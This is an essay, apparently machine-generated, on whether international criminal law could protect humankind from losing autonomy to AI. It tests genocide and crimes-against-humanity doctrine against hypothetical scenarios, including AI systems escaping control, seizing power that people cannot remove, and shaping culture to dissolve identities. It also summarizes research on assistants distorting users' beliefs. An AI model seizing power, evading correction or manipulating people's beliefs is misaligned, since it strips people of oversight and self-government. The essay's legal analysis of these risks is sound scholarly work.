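# Legal Protection of Humankind Against the Loss of Autonomy to Machines

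## What losing autonomy to machines would mean, and how law grades grave harms

How to legally protect humankind from losing its autonomy to machines is a question for both international law and artificial intelligence (AI) research. International law already has names for the worst things people do to one another. Genocide is killing or certain other acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Crimes against humanity are murder, enslavement, torture and similar acts committed as part of a broad attack on civilians. Treaties also oblige states to protect life and to respect peoples' right to determine their own political future.

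The drafters of these rules had human wrongdoers in mind. AI researchers have since described an outcome that fits this assumption poorly, in which humankind, meaning all human beings together, lives on, perhaps very well, but no longer runs its own affairs. Nobody knows how likely that is, but some legislators were worried enough to introduce bills in 2026 against superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in practically all intellectual tasks. Whether the older categories of law already cover such a loss is less clear than these legislators or their critics tend to assume.

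### A person's autonomy and a people's

Autonomy began as a political word, from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), a city-state was autonomous if it could make its own laws and run its own affairs without a foreign power's control. With one exception, the Greeks did not explicitly apply the word to persons, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. In the eighteenth century, Jean-Jacques Rousseau still thought of self-legislation as something citizens do jointly.

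Most philosophers now apply the word "autonomy" to individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and do not come from manipulation or distortion. Autonomy differs from freedom in that it depends on whether the desires behind an act are the person's own, rather than on whether anything stops the person from acting. An addicted smoker with money and a shop nearby is free to smoke, but may have no autonomy over smoking.

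Collective autonomy, which is closer to the Greek sense, is the continuing ability of people to decide together who governs them and how, and to reverse those decisions. A people that votes to give up all later votes exercises collective autonomy in that vote but then loses it, because it can no longer reverse the decision.

Individuals and communities can lose autonomy independently of each other. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, imagine someone who values a forest that a local development would clear but, having no time, asks an AI assistant to draft a comment to the authorities. The draft misstates that person's view. The person has lost some autonomy, but the town has not, so long as officials still weigh comments and voters can still replace the officials. The reverse would happen if every resident wrote a sincere, well-informed comment but an automated planning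 system ignored them all and nobody had the power to replace it. Each resident would still think and choose for herself, but the town would have lost its say. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes a compatible view of control in general, describing it as something that exists at several scales, starting with the individual, and is not binary.

Researchers can already measure some of the individual losses. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, which employed two of the four authors. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a potentially distorted picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle,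 and users gave the worrying exchanges higher approval than average. These figures measure the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what a user went on to do. They also cover only individuals, and a population could do badly on all of them while still being able to vote its government out.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) extends the loss of autonomy from individuals to the whole species. He imagines AI that acts in people's best interests. Once its decisions are reliably better than theirs, anyone who insists on deciding accepts a worse result, so people stop deciding, and skills such as critical thinking weaken. He compares the position of the entire human race to that of a person under conservatorship, for whom a guardian makes decisions because they cannot look after their own interests.

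Krook holds that no reward could make up for losing autonomy. Slaveholders in the American South defended slavery by claiming that slaves were happy, and Krook replies that a captive's happiness is not real happiness. This reply depends on a psychological claim that a contented population would deny. His stronger argument, taken from political philosophy, is that a free person is not subject to another's arbitrary power, however pleasant the treatment. His comparison with conservatorship also fails on a legal point, because a court appoints a conservator and can end the arrangement, but no court would have authority over a conservator of humankind.

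Humanity could survive and still lose its autonomy. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over civilisation's direction. By contrast, the survivors of a catastrophe that killed billions could still rebuild and govern themselves. On their definition, delegating decisions to machines amounts to permanent disempowerment only when people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. They add that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove permanence, which would make it difficult for a court to decide whether the loss had happened.

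The autonomous existence of humankind, the interest whose legal protection is in question, therefore has two parts: survival and collective autonomy.

### Four cases

AI researchers usually discuss these dangers under the heading "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the phrase to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it both to people passively ceding control and to AI systems actively undermining it. This broad usage suits a research agenda, but a judge has to establish who did what, in what state of mind, and with what result, and the scenarios differ greatly on those points. The four hypothetical cases that follow therefore specify these facts.

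*Deliberate destruction*: people set out to kill every human being and use AI as the means. They want that result. Since nobody could hold a trial after a complete success, the case includes the attempt that fails. (Other classifications of extinction scenarios are finer; Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort them by who, if anyone, intends to kill.)

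In *reckless release*, a developer builds a system knowing that it may escape control and kill on a vast scale. The developer wants nobody to die, but has no reason that justifies the risk. The system escapes and kills very many people, though not everyone.

In a *bloodless takeover*, AI systems gain and hold decisive power over human affairs. The systems keep people alive and comfortable, but people cannot remove them, overrule them or change the terms of the arrangement. The definition applies whether or not any human intended or foresaw the takeover.

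In a *gradual handover*, firms, states and voters delegate decisions to AI step by step until they cannot take power back. Each step may be lawful and sensible on its own. No AI system seizes power, and the loss may have no identifiable date.

### How people could hand over power without meaning to

Gradual handover needs more explanation than the other cases, because it is not obvious why people with votes, property and armies would end up unable to use them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer a mechanism. They argue that economies and states serve human interests today partly because people steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because neither can function without people. Their argument depends on the second reason.

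A firm needs workers, so it has to offer terms that people will accept. Workers then spend their wages, which steers production towards things people want. A state needs the same people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey its laws. Even a dictator needs some of them to cooperate willingly, and a government that treats people badly enough faces strikes, tax evasion, desertion or revolt.

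If AI can do people's work better and for less money, a firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them. A state with slow human officials and expensive human soldiers falls behind its rivals. Leaders therefore have reason to switch even if they would prefer not to. Once they have switched, tax revenue comes from automated production and machines do the policing. Elections and consumer choice may both continue, but a government or firm that ignores the public loses much less by doing so.

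Kulveit and colleagues find a rough precedent in rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens' work, so they have less reason to answer to those citizens. The precedent understates the problem in one respect, because a heavily automated state might not need the human soldiers and police that an oil state still needs.

People who lose influence in one system normally push back through another, as when voters get the state to regulate an industry. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this remedy weakens too, because the losses reinforce each other. Economic power brings political influence, AI-generated culture changes what people want and believe, and the resulting politics makes further automation easier. Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage in which teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people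 working alone. If the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, important work could drift away from human values before AI agents compete with people directly.

The end state could be relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, or absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to secure even what they need to live. The test case includes only the irreversible loss of power, and leaves out deaths and hunger because existing law might cover those for other reasons.

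Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the society in this account is implausibly passive. He objects that the account describes how each loss leads to the next but omits the feedback that slows a process down, as when people notice what is happening, organise, and sometimes force a reversal. His standard example of how belief changes events is the bank run, where customers' fear that a bank will fail makes it fail. He expects similar dynamics, including serious social conflict, before or during the spread of AI.

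This is a good objection to treating gradual handover as the default future, but a weaker one to the claim that handover is possible. People resist through strikes, tax refusal and soldiers' refusal to fire, and automation weakens all of these. A protest that would succeed early in the process might fail later. If so, a legal rule would have to take effect while people still have the power to enforce it.

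### What makes an act a crime, and a grave one

A criminal offence has several elements, and the prosecution has to prove each of them. They include an act, or sometimes a failure to act, and fault, the state of mind that goes with it. Someone who shoots a rival on purpose and someone who fires a gun for fun in a crowded street may both kill someone, but most legal systems treat them differently. The second person was reckless, meaning that he knowingly took an unjustified risk of a harm he did not want.

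A criminal prohibition exists to guard a protected interest, such as life in the case of murder or property in the case of theft. Legislators can also guard an interest indirectly by creating an endangerment offence, which is complete as soon as the danger exists, whether or not harm follows. Drunk driving, for example, is an offence even if the driver doesn't crash.

International crimes usually require a contextual element, a wider circumstance that turns an ordinary crime into an international one. The main text is the Rome Statute (1998), the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Under its Article 7, murder becomes a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population and the killer knows of the attack. For genocide, the decisive addition is the killer's special intent to destroy a protected group as such, in whole or in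 part.

The same killing can be a murder, a crime against humanity or an act of genocide, depending on its setting and purpose. The number of dead is only part of what makes a crime grave, and some of the acts in the Statute involve no killing, such as deportation or the forcible transfer of a group's children to another group. The absence of bloodshed would therefore not by itself place a takeover outside international criminal law.

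A prosecutor cannot argue that the permanent subjection of humankind should count as genocide because it is as bad. Article 22 of the Rome Statute contains the old principle *nullum crimen sine lege*, no crime without law. The conduct must have been a crime within the Court's jurisdiction when it took place. Judges must construe definitions strictly, may not extend them by analogy, and must resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. The article also leaves room for conduct to be criminal under international law independently of the Statute, but that does not widen what the Court may try.

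The principle protects defendants from judges who invent offences after the fact, and few lawyers would want to give it up. But it makes a gradual handover to machines harder to prosecute. If the decisive steps take many years and a new offence is created partway through, the offence does not cover the earlier steps.

### Persons, states and two courts

The International Criminal Court, a permanent court in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression. It takes a case only where national courts are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly. Article 25 limits its jurisdiction to natural persons, meaning human beings. The court therefore cannot try an AI system, the company that built it or the state that paid for it, so a prosecutor has to find a responsible executive, engineer or official.

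States answer under a different body of law, which involves no criminal conviction or prison sentence. A state is responsible when conduct that the law attributes to it breaches an international obligation. Such conduct includes its officials' acts and, where the state had a duty to prevent something, their inaction. The state must then stop the breach and make reparation. Article 25 of the Rome Statute expressly leaves this responsibility intact, so trying individuals does not relieve their state of it.

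Disputes of this kind can go to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, which also sits in The Hague. Only states can be parties, and only if they have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. The court also gives advisory opinions on legal questions when authorised UN bodies request them. After the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica in Bosnia, a special UN tribunal convicted individual officers, and in 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had not itself committed the genocide but had breached its duty to prevent it.

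## In what sense humankind is the victim of a crime

The phrase "crimes against humanity" suggests that humankind itself can be a victim. If it can, taking away its self-government might be such a crime even if nobody is hurt. But lawyers and philosophers disagree about what the phrase means, and most of them developed their theories to explain massacres.

### Two meanings of "humanity"

"Crimes against humanity" became a legal category in 1945, in the Charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, chose the phrase after consulting the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht. The legal philosopher Luban (2004) writes in *A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity* that they left no record of their reasons, apparently to avoid controversy. In 1919 the United States had objected to a similar proposal because the "laws of humanity" had no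 specific content.

"Humanity" can mean humankind or humanness, the quality of being human. It can also mean compassion, but many ordinary crimes are merciless too, so that sense does little to explain what distinguishes crimes against humanity. German has separate words for the first two senses, *Menschheit* and *Menschlichkeit*. English uses "humanity" for both, which makes them easy to confuse.

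If "humanity" in "crimes against humanity" means humankind, it refers to the victim. Luban compares this reading with ordinary criminal law. If one man punches another, the victim can sue for damages, but the state can also prosecute, even after the two have settled, because an assault also wrongs the community. A crime against humanity would likewise wrong all people. If "humanity" instead means humanness, it refers to what the crime damages, as "peace" does in the Nuremberg Charter's "crimes against peace".

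An act can concern all of humankind or degrade someone's humanity without doing both. Everyone has an interest in preventing grave environmental destruction, although what is destroyed is not human. An especially sadistic murder may degrade its victim's humanity without concerning the whole species.

If "humanity" in "crimes against humanity" means humankind, the victim of a bloodless machine takeover is easy to identify, because the takeover affects everyone. A prosecutor would still have to show that the law protects what they lost. If "humanity" instead means humanness, the law protects self-government only if governing oneself is part of being human. If being human mainly means having life, health and decent treatment, a takeover that preserved these might not harm anything the law protects.

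In *The Concept of Humanity in International Criminal Law*, Atadjanov (2022) favours reading "humanity" as humanness. He finds no accepted definition of "humanity" in treaties or case law, and he concludes that the "laws of humanity" are not strictly legal norms. Humanness, as he uses it, covers people's most fundamental interests, which leaves open whether self-government is one of them. He reports a more specific view from the German jurist Gustav Radbruch, who thought in 1947 that crimes against humanity destroy human culture, treat human existence cruelly and dishonour human dignity. A gentle takeover by machines need not destroy culture or involve cruelty, so a prosecutor would have to rely on dignity. Living under rulers one can never remove may well be undignified, but the subjects of most hereditary monarchies also lived that way.

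### Whether the victim has to be a group

The political theorist Hannah Arendt attended the 1961 trial in Jerusalem of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. She wanted to explain why the Holocaust wronged more than its direct victims. As Luban presents it, her argument starts from the premise that human beings are diverse, and that words such as "mankind" would have no meaning without this diversity. Genocide is an attempt to eliminate a people, so it attacks human diversity itself and injures all of humankind, even though the killers target one people.

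Luban objects that Arendt conflates the diversity of groups with the diversity of individuals. Members of the same people also differ from one another, and a person is more than a list of the groups she belongs to. A theory that locates humanity in the variety of groups leaves out the value of individuals apart from their groups. The political theorist Richard Vernon has a simpler objection. Even if human groups were as alike as beehives, it would still be a crime against humanity for one to exterminate another. The best reply is that Arendt was explaining genocide, which is a crime against groups as such, and Luban accepts that her argument makes sense for that crime.

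A bloodless takeover could leave every nation, language and religion in place, so it need not attack the diversity of groups. Arendt's wider political thought is more useful here. Luban notes that she linked human individuality to the ability to imagine a different world and act to bring it about. After a takeover, people could still imagine a different world but could not bring it about if the AI systems objected. Arendt did not define any crime in those terms, though.

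Larry May's *Crimes Against Humanity: A Normative Account* (2005) asks what would justify outsiders in overriding a state's sovereignty. His security principle holds that a state loses its right to keep outsiders out if it deprives its people of physical security or subsistence, or cannot or will not protect them from others who do. This may justify intervention, but May thinks that an international trial of an individual also requires serious harm to the international community. He calls this the international harm principle. As Bergsmo, Buis and Song (2022) explain in *Protected Interests in International Criminal Law*, May looks for one of two signs of such harm. Either the perpetrators harmed their victims for a reason such as group membership rather than for their individual characteristics, or a state or other collective was behind the crime.

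Andrew Altman (2006) calls harm to humanity a "persistent fiction". A massacre in one country may horrify people elsewhere, but it leaves most of them no worse off. Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman think that international courts do not need this fiction, because widespread or systematic violations of basic rights are enough to override a state's claim to run its own affairs. A defender of May could reply that when someone is attacked for belonging to a group, any other member could have been the target, so the attack threatens them too. That is true, but it extends the harm only to the rest of the group.

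Altman's objection does not apply to a bloodless takeover, which would affect everyone. May's theory still fails there, because its security principle covers physical security and subsistence, and the AI systems would provide both. There would also be no outsiders to intervene. The theory is better suited to threats to survival, and Catriona McKinnon has drawn on it in proposing a crime of endangering humankind.

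Massimo Renzo (2012), in *Crimes Against Humanity and the Limits of International Criminal Law*, argues that a crime against humanity needs no collective element, such as an organised attack or a large number of victims, so some isolated violations would count. He thinks that people answer to their fellow citizens for ordinary crimes, but to all other human beings for violating the most basic human rights, because the victims hold those rights simply as human beings.

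The obvious objection is that this would require an international court to try every murder. Renzo can answer that a wrong may concern all human beings without needing an international trial. If a national court deals with the murderer properly, it has done what humankind could ask.

Renzo's theory removes two obstacles to prosecuting a takeover, since a prosecutor would not need to prove an attack or find a guilty group. The remaining difficulty is whether the right to take part in government is basic enough. Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes it. But an official who unlawfully turns one voter away also violates that right, and hardly anyone would call this a crime against humanity. A takeover is much worse because everyone loses the right together and cannot win it back. Renzo's theory gives no special weight to this, because he has removed the collective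 element.

### People as political animals

Politics is central to Luban's own theory. He looks for the view of human nature implied by existing law, rather than starting from one of his own, and finds that the law treats people as political animals. His argument has roughly four steps.

1. People need to live in groups, but each person is also an individual with interests that the group can threaten. Tigers do not have this problem because they live alone, and ants do not have it because they are hardly individuals.
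2. People therefore need political organisation to set the terms on which they live together, and nobody can realistically opt out of it.
3. In a crime against humanity, an organised group turns political power against people under its control because of the population they belong to. This violates both their individuality and their need to live in groups. Luban calls it "politics gone cancerous".
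4. Everyone has to live under some political power, and everyone has neighbours from another group. All human beings therefore have an interest in stopping such crimes, wherever they happen.

Luban admits that the cruelty of murder, torture and enslavement seems to fit his theory least well, because cruelty alone might explain why they are on the list, with little reference to politics. He answers that national law already punishes very cruel acts, and that the international crime adds a limit on politics, which may be ruthless but must never again include these acts. Bergsmo and colleagues also point out that an interest in healthy politics does not exclude human rights violations by states in general, so Luban needs some further condition to keep the category small.

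This theory seems to cover a bloodless takeover better than the others do. Luban describes human life as a perpetual negotiation over the terms on which people belong to society. A takeover ends the negotiation, because people can no longer change the terms. Luban also mentions autonomy among the features that philosophers have thought central to being human, and he accepts that each feature could have a corresponding crime. His example is kidnapping people and destroying their reason by brain surgery. But he adds that these are plainly not the crimes that the treaties define.

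Luban also requires an attack, which keeps his category small and excludes a bloodless takeover. For him, an attack is under way and getting worse, and it includes violence. A stable system of subordination, such as the position of women through most of history, is not enough. Without this limit, he argues, most of the world would be guilty of crimes against humanity. The listed crimes are the ones that "turn our stomachs", and he concedes that no principle separates them from the evils left off the list, such as denial of the right to vote.

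Not everyone accepts his reading of "attack". In 1998 the UN tribunal for Rwanda wrote that an attack could be non-violent, and gave the example of "exerting pressure on the population to act in a particular manner". A takeover might qualify under that definition. Luban rejects the definition as far too vague, because it could make a law about the language of traffic signs a crime against humanity.

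Luban sees crimes against humanity as newer than the subjugation practiced by empires. The Romans and the Ottomans often treated other peoples harshly, but generally wanted to rule them rather than persecute or exterminate them. AI systems that ruled a comfortable population would have more in common with those empires than with Nazi Germany, which suggests that Luban would not consider their takeover a crime against humanity.

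The theory also assumes that one organised group of people attacks another. Humankind might qualify as the victim, because Luban allows any population to count, and in a takeover the AI systems would rule people for being human, not for anything they had done. The perpetrator is harder to identify. If a company's leaders or an army used AI to seize power, they would be the kind of organised group that Luban has in mind. If the systems took power without human direction, there would be no such group, and in a gradual handover there might be no attacker at all.

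One could extend Luban's reasoning to AI, because people are in danger from any power they cannot escape, whether or not a human holds it. Luban thinks that modern methods of administration, tracking and killing have strengthened everyone's interest in stopping these crimes. The extension seems reasonable, but it would also have to drop his requirement of violence. A court could not make these changes itself, since the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend a crime by analogy.

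### Unity as a protected interest

If the existing crime does not fit, legislators could ask which interest a new one should protect. Lawyers in Germany and several other countries call such an interest a *Rechtsgut* (legal good). According to Bergsmo and colleagues, Johann Birnbaum probably introduced the idea in 1834. A legislator may make conduct criminal only if it violates a *Rechtsgut* and punishing it serves to protect that good.

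National law usually uses collective goods of this kind to protect the state and its institutions, which is why treason and election fraud are crimes. Humankind has no government or parliament for a coup to overthrow. Bergsmo and colleagues conclude that international criminal law has to understand collective goods quite differently.

They examine several candidates. They link international peace and security mainly to the crime of aggression, partly because some war crimes are too small to threaten world peace. Humanity is another candidate, subject to the disagreements described above. They give most attention to a third, the unity of humankind, meaning good relations between communities that depend on each other and recognise each other as equals. They consider this unity necessary for human survival, and argue that violence between communities damages it in a way that ordinary crime does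 not.

Those who consider humankind the victim of a crime rely mainly on the preamble to the Rome Statute, which describes peoples as joined by "common bonds" in a "delicate mosaic" that could shatter at any time. A preamble does not create crimes, but it can help judges interpret the articles that do.

Other treaties refer to humankind as a whole. A 1954 convention on protecting cultural property in war speaks of the "cultural heritage of all mankind". The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes the exploration of space the "province of all mankind", and the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind". The Paris Agreement calls climate change a "common concern of humankind". Anyone who wants states to reaffirm the unity of humankind, as a value more basic than peace or friendly relations between states, can cite these treaties. However, they are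 about things that people share, such as culture, the seabed and the climate, and none of them requires that people continue to govern themselves.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to convene a conference to negotiate a convention on crimes against humanity (International Commission of Jurists, 2026), which will give states an opportunity to write new law. Ms. Magazine's *Serious Work Begins to Create a Treaty on Crimes Against Humanity* (2026) criticizes the talks for often focusing on crimes and losing sight of the aim of protecting all humankind. Salim Nakhjavani and Melody Mirzaagha argue, in the volume edited by Bergsmo and colleagues, that the idea of unity could shape such a convention.

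Protecting unity may not protect autonomy. If unity means peaceful relations between communities, a takeover might even improve it, since AI systems that controlled every army could stop wars. Bergsmo and colleagues acknowledge that rulers can misuse the idea, as Alexander the Great and the Romans did when they spoke of unity while building empires. They say they do not mean unity as a tool of oppression or conformity, but it is unclear whether that excludes an empire that treated its subjects well.

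Nakhjavani and Mirzaagha define unity differently, as "the capacity to pursue common goals in a purposeful and co-ordinated manner", which is much closer to collective autonomy. After a takeover, people could pursue only the common goals that the AI systems permitted. Unity in this sense is probably the most promising of the proposed interests, although Nakhjavani and Mirzaagha were considering aggression between states, not AI.

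No treaty recognises such an interest yet, but states are free to do so. Bergsmo and colleagues quote the international judge Georg Nolte, who holds that community interests do not exist objectively and that people have to establish them. They also warn that no community interest automatically outranks the others. A government wanting to delegate more decisions to AI could therefore argue that this serves peace or economic development.

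### Who can bring a claim for humankind

To bring a legal claim, one needs legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. States, companies and the United Nations have it, but humankind does not, so it cannot sue, sign a treaty or hire a lawyer.

By "humankind", Luban means all individual human beings, each of whom has an interest in preventing crimes against humanity. He doesn't think humankind is a collective entity. Sinja Graf, by contrast, argues in *The Humanity of Universal Crime* (2021) that the idea of a universal crime presupposes a collective humanity that someone can injure. However, Graf is discussing a political idea, which does not give humankind standing in court.

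Collective autonomy can be a protected interest on Luban's view too. When a country stops holding elections, each voter loses her share in a decision she used to make with others. Each person would lose a similar share in a takeover by machines. A criminal trial also does not require a victim with legal personality. Many countries punish cruelty to animals, for example, even though animals cannot sue.

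Claims between states differ because a state has to bring them. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice stated that some obligations are so important that every state has a legal interest in their performance. Lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes*, "towards all". The Court included obligations that arise from the basic rights of the human person. A state can thus complain about a breach that harmed neither it nor its citizens. The Gambia relied on a similar principle, under the Genocide Convention, when it sued Myanmar in 2019 over the treatment of the Rohingya.

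This partly makes up for humankind's lack of legal personality. But a state complaining about a takeover would first have to identify an obligation that another state had breached. It would also need a court with jurisdiction over both states, which *erga omnes* status does not provide.

The complaint would also depend on governments, and Luban doubts that they can speak for humankind. A government's first duty is to its own citizens, and the UN's political authority rests on the consent of states. This is a particular problem in a gradual handover, because if nearly every government is delegating its work to AI, none has much reason to accuse another of doing so.

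Luban would base the right to punish on individuals instead. He argues that a crime against humanity wrongs every person, so in principle anyone may act against the criminal. He calls this "vigilante jurisdiction" but regards actual vigilantes as monstrous, because they cannot be trusted to establish guilt or to punish in proportion. He would therefore leave punishment to any national or international court that can hold a fair trial. Such a court could try people who had attempted a takeover and failed. If they had succeeded, it could enforce its judgment only if the AI systems allowed it.

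## Genocide

Genocide is the international crime whose definition refers most directly to ending the existence of a whole group of people. The Polish-Jewish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word in 1944 from the Greek *genos* (race or tribe) and the Latin *-cide* (killing). In 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention, which makes genocide a crime in peacetime as well as in war. The crime's definition is narrower than the word suggests, which may limit its use as a basis for protecting humankind.

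### The 1948 definition

Article II of the Convention lists five acts:

- killing members of a group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, in whole or in part
- imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group
- forcibly transferring its children to another group

Such an act is genocide only if the person who commits it has the special intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". Article 6 of the Rome Statute repeats this definition. The Convention also makes it a crime to attempt genocide, conspire to commit it, incite it directly and publicly, or be an accomplice to it.

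Martin (2026) notes in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that the definition requires neither the scale of the Holocaust nor, in principle, any killing. A government could commit genocide without killing anyone if it took every child from a small people so that they would grow up as members of another. Conversely, mass killing may fall outside the definition. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of at least 1.5 million people in Cambodia in the 1970s, but a UN-backed court convicted its leaders of genocide only over two minorities, the Vietnamese and the Cham. Most of the dead belonged to the Khmer majority, and the regime killed many of them as supposed political enemies. Political groups are not on the Convention's list of protected groups, so prosecutors relied on charges of crimes against humanity instead.

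Special intent also requires more than choosing victims by their ethnicity or religion. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice held that such a choice shows discrimination, but that genocide requires the aim of destroying the group itself. If the aim is to destroy only part of a group, that part must be substantial. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that the roughly 40,000 Muslims of Srebrenica were a substantial part of Bosnia's Muslims because the town was so important to the rest of the group.

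### Whether killing everyone is genocide

Killing every human being would destroy every national, ethnic, racial and religious group, so it would arguably be genocide many times over. The definition does not limit genocide to attacks on a single group, and anyone who wants all people dead also wants the members of each group dead. It would also be odd if exterminating one people were genocide but exterminating all peoples were not.

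The argument against this conclusion relies on the words "as such". Suppose a man sinks a ferry to drown everyone on board, and the passengers include all the members of a village choir. He destroys the choir, perhaps knowingly, but that is not part of his purpose. Someone who wanted humankind dead could have the same attitude to Armenians or Catholics, and would kill them just as readily if they belonged to no group.

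The Genocide Convention protects national, ethnical, racial and religious groups, and humankind is not on that list. All four are divisions within humankind, and the phrase "human race" does not make everyone a racial group. In its 1998 *Akayesu* judgment, the Rwanda tribunal defined a racial group by hereditary physical traits often associated with a region, and such traits distinguish some people from others.

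The same judgment contains the best support for including humankind, because the judges thought the Convention's drafters had meant to protect any stable and permanent group that people usually join by birth. Humankind fits that description, and someone trying to end it would be targeting it as such. But later judges have generally protected only the four kinds of group that the Convention lists. In 2007 the International Court of Justice also rejected Bosnia's attempt to define the victims as "non-Serbs", because a protected group needs positive characteristics of its own. A group defined as "everyone" is unlikely to meet that requirement either.

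Some scholars would relax the intent requirement. Martin identifies whether intent means purpose or knowledge as a disputed question. If knowledge were enough, a person planning to kill everyone would have a much weaker defence, since he would almost certainly know that every group would disappear. But international courts have generally required purpose.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon 2026) leaves open whether human extinction would be genocide, and points to two obstacles, the requirement of special intent and the limited list of protected groups. Alexander and Simon think that extinction caused by AI would probably be a crime against humanity. The text of the legal definition and most of the case law weigh against classifying it as genocide. Killing everyone would not be genocide merely because every group died with its members, but it could be if the killer also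 wanted to eliminate a particular people.

This result fits badly with Arendt's view of genocide as an attack on human diversity, since killing everyone would leave no diversity. But judges have to apply the definition states adopted, so some writers have proposed a separate crime of omnicide, the killing of everyone.

### Why the Convention does not protect self-rule

Lemkin's idea of genocide was broader than the Convention's. In *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944), he described genocide as a coordinated plan to destroy the essential foundations of the life of national groups, with the aim of annihilating the groups themselves. Mass killing was one method, but an occupier could also attack a group's political institutions, culture, language, religion and economy, and then impose its own way of life on whoever remained. For example, Lemkin described how Germany had abolished local self-government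 in annexed areas such as western Poland and Luxembourg.

Lemkin was one of three experts who helped the UN Secretariat prepare a first draft of the Convention in 1947. It covered physical genocide, biological genocide (preventing births) and cultural genocide. The other two experts, Henri Donnedieu de Vabres and Vespasian Pella, thought the cultural part stretched the concept too far. A later draft narrowed cultural genocide to acts such as banning a group's language or destroying its libraries, schools and places of worship. In October 1948 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 25 to 16 to leave it out.

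Denmark's delegate objected that it would be disproportionate to put gas chambers and the closing of libraries in one convention. Other delegates thought that cultural protection belonged in human rights law. Some states also opposed including cultural genocide because they ruled colonies or were pressing indigenous peoples to assimilate. The committee did keep one element of cultural genocide when it added the forcible transfer of children to the list of genocidal acts.

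Half a century later, General Radislav Krstić's trial before the Yugoslavia tribunal tested this limit. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed between 7,000 and 8,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica and bussed out the women, young children and elderly people. The trial judges convicted Krstić of genocide in 2001. They held that the law protects a group's physical and biological existence, and that an attack only on its culture or identity is not genocide, although it may be evidence of intent to destroy the group physically.

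In 2004 the appeal judges agreed that the killings at Srebrenica were genocide. They reasoned that killing so many men could stop this traditional community from having another generation, and they rejected the defence's argument that people who wanted to destroy the community would not have let the women and children go. But they reduced Krstić's conviction to aiding and abetting genocide, because the evidence showed that he knew of others' genocidal intent but not that he shared it.

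Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen dissented in part. He accepted that the listed acts are physical or biological but argued that the intent need not be. In his view, intangible ties make a group's members a social unit, so someone who kills members to dissolve those ties, and succeeds, has destroyed the group even if most of its members live. Shahabuddeen denied that this amounted to recognising cultural genocide, because burning libraries would still not be genocide without a listed act.

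Germany's Constitutional Court had taken a similar view in 2000, in the case of Nikola Jorgić, a Bosnian Serb. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that this was a reasonable reading of the offence in German law. But in *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the International Court of Justice kept the offence limited to physical or biological destruction. Shahabuddeen's argument explains well what a group is, and it would help a people whose oppressors killed some of its members and scattered the rest, but not the victims of a bloodless takeover, because he too required one of the acts listed in the Genocide Convention.

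### How a law closer to Lemkin's would treat a takeover

If states had kept the 1948 draft provision on cultural genocide, it would have applied to AI systems that suppressed languages or closed churches, assuming that someone could be held responsible for the systems' conduct. It would not have applied to systems that took only political power, because it protected language, religion and culture but did not mention parliaments or elections.

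A law based on Raphael Lemkin's *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* would come closer to covering a machine takeover than the Genocide Convention does. Lemkin wrote that Germany had ended self-government in the territories it annexed, and a takeover would end it everywhere. A prosecutor could argue that self-government is one of the "essential foundations of the life of national groups" in Lemkin's definition of genocide.

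The defence could reply that Lemkin was describing methods of annihilating nations, and that a nation can survive without self-government. Lemkin's own country, Poland, lost its independence in 1795, when Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves, but the Polish nation still existed when a Polish state returned in 1918. If loss of self-government were enough to constitute genocide, nearly every conquest in history would have been genocide. Lemkin also wrote of an oppressor that imposes its own national pattern, and AI systems might have none.

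The defence seems to have the better argument if culture remains intact, but culture might not remain so. If AI systems deliberately used the culture they generate to dissolve national identities, their rule would be much closer to what Lemkin described. A gradual handover would still fall outside his definition, because it involves no coordinated plan.

### The ruling against Myanmar and the test of intent

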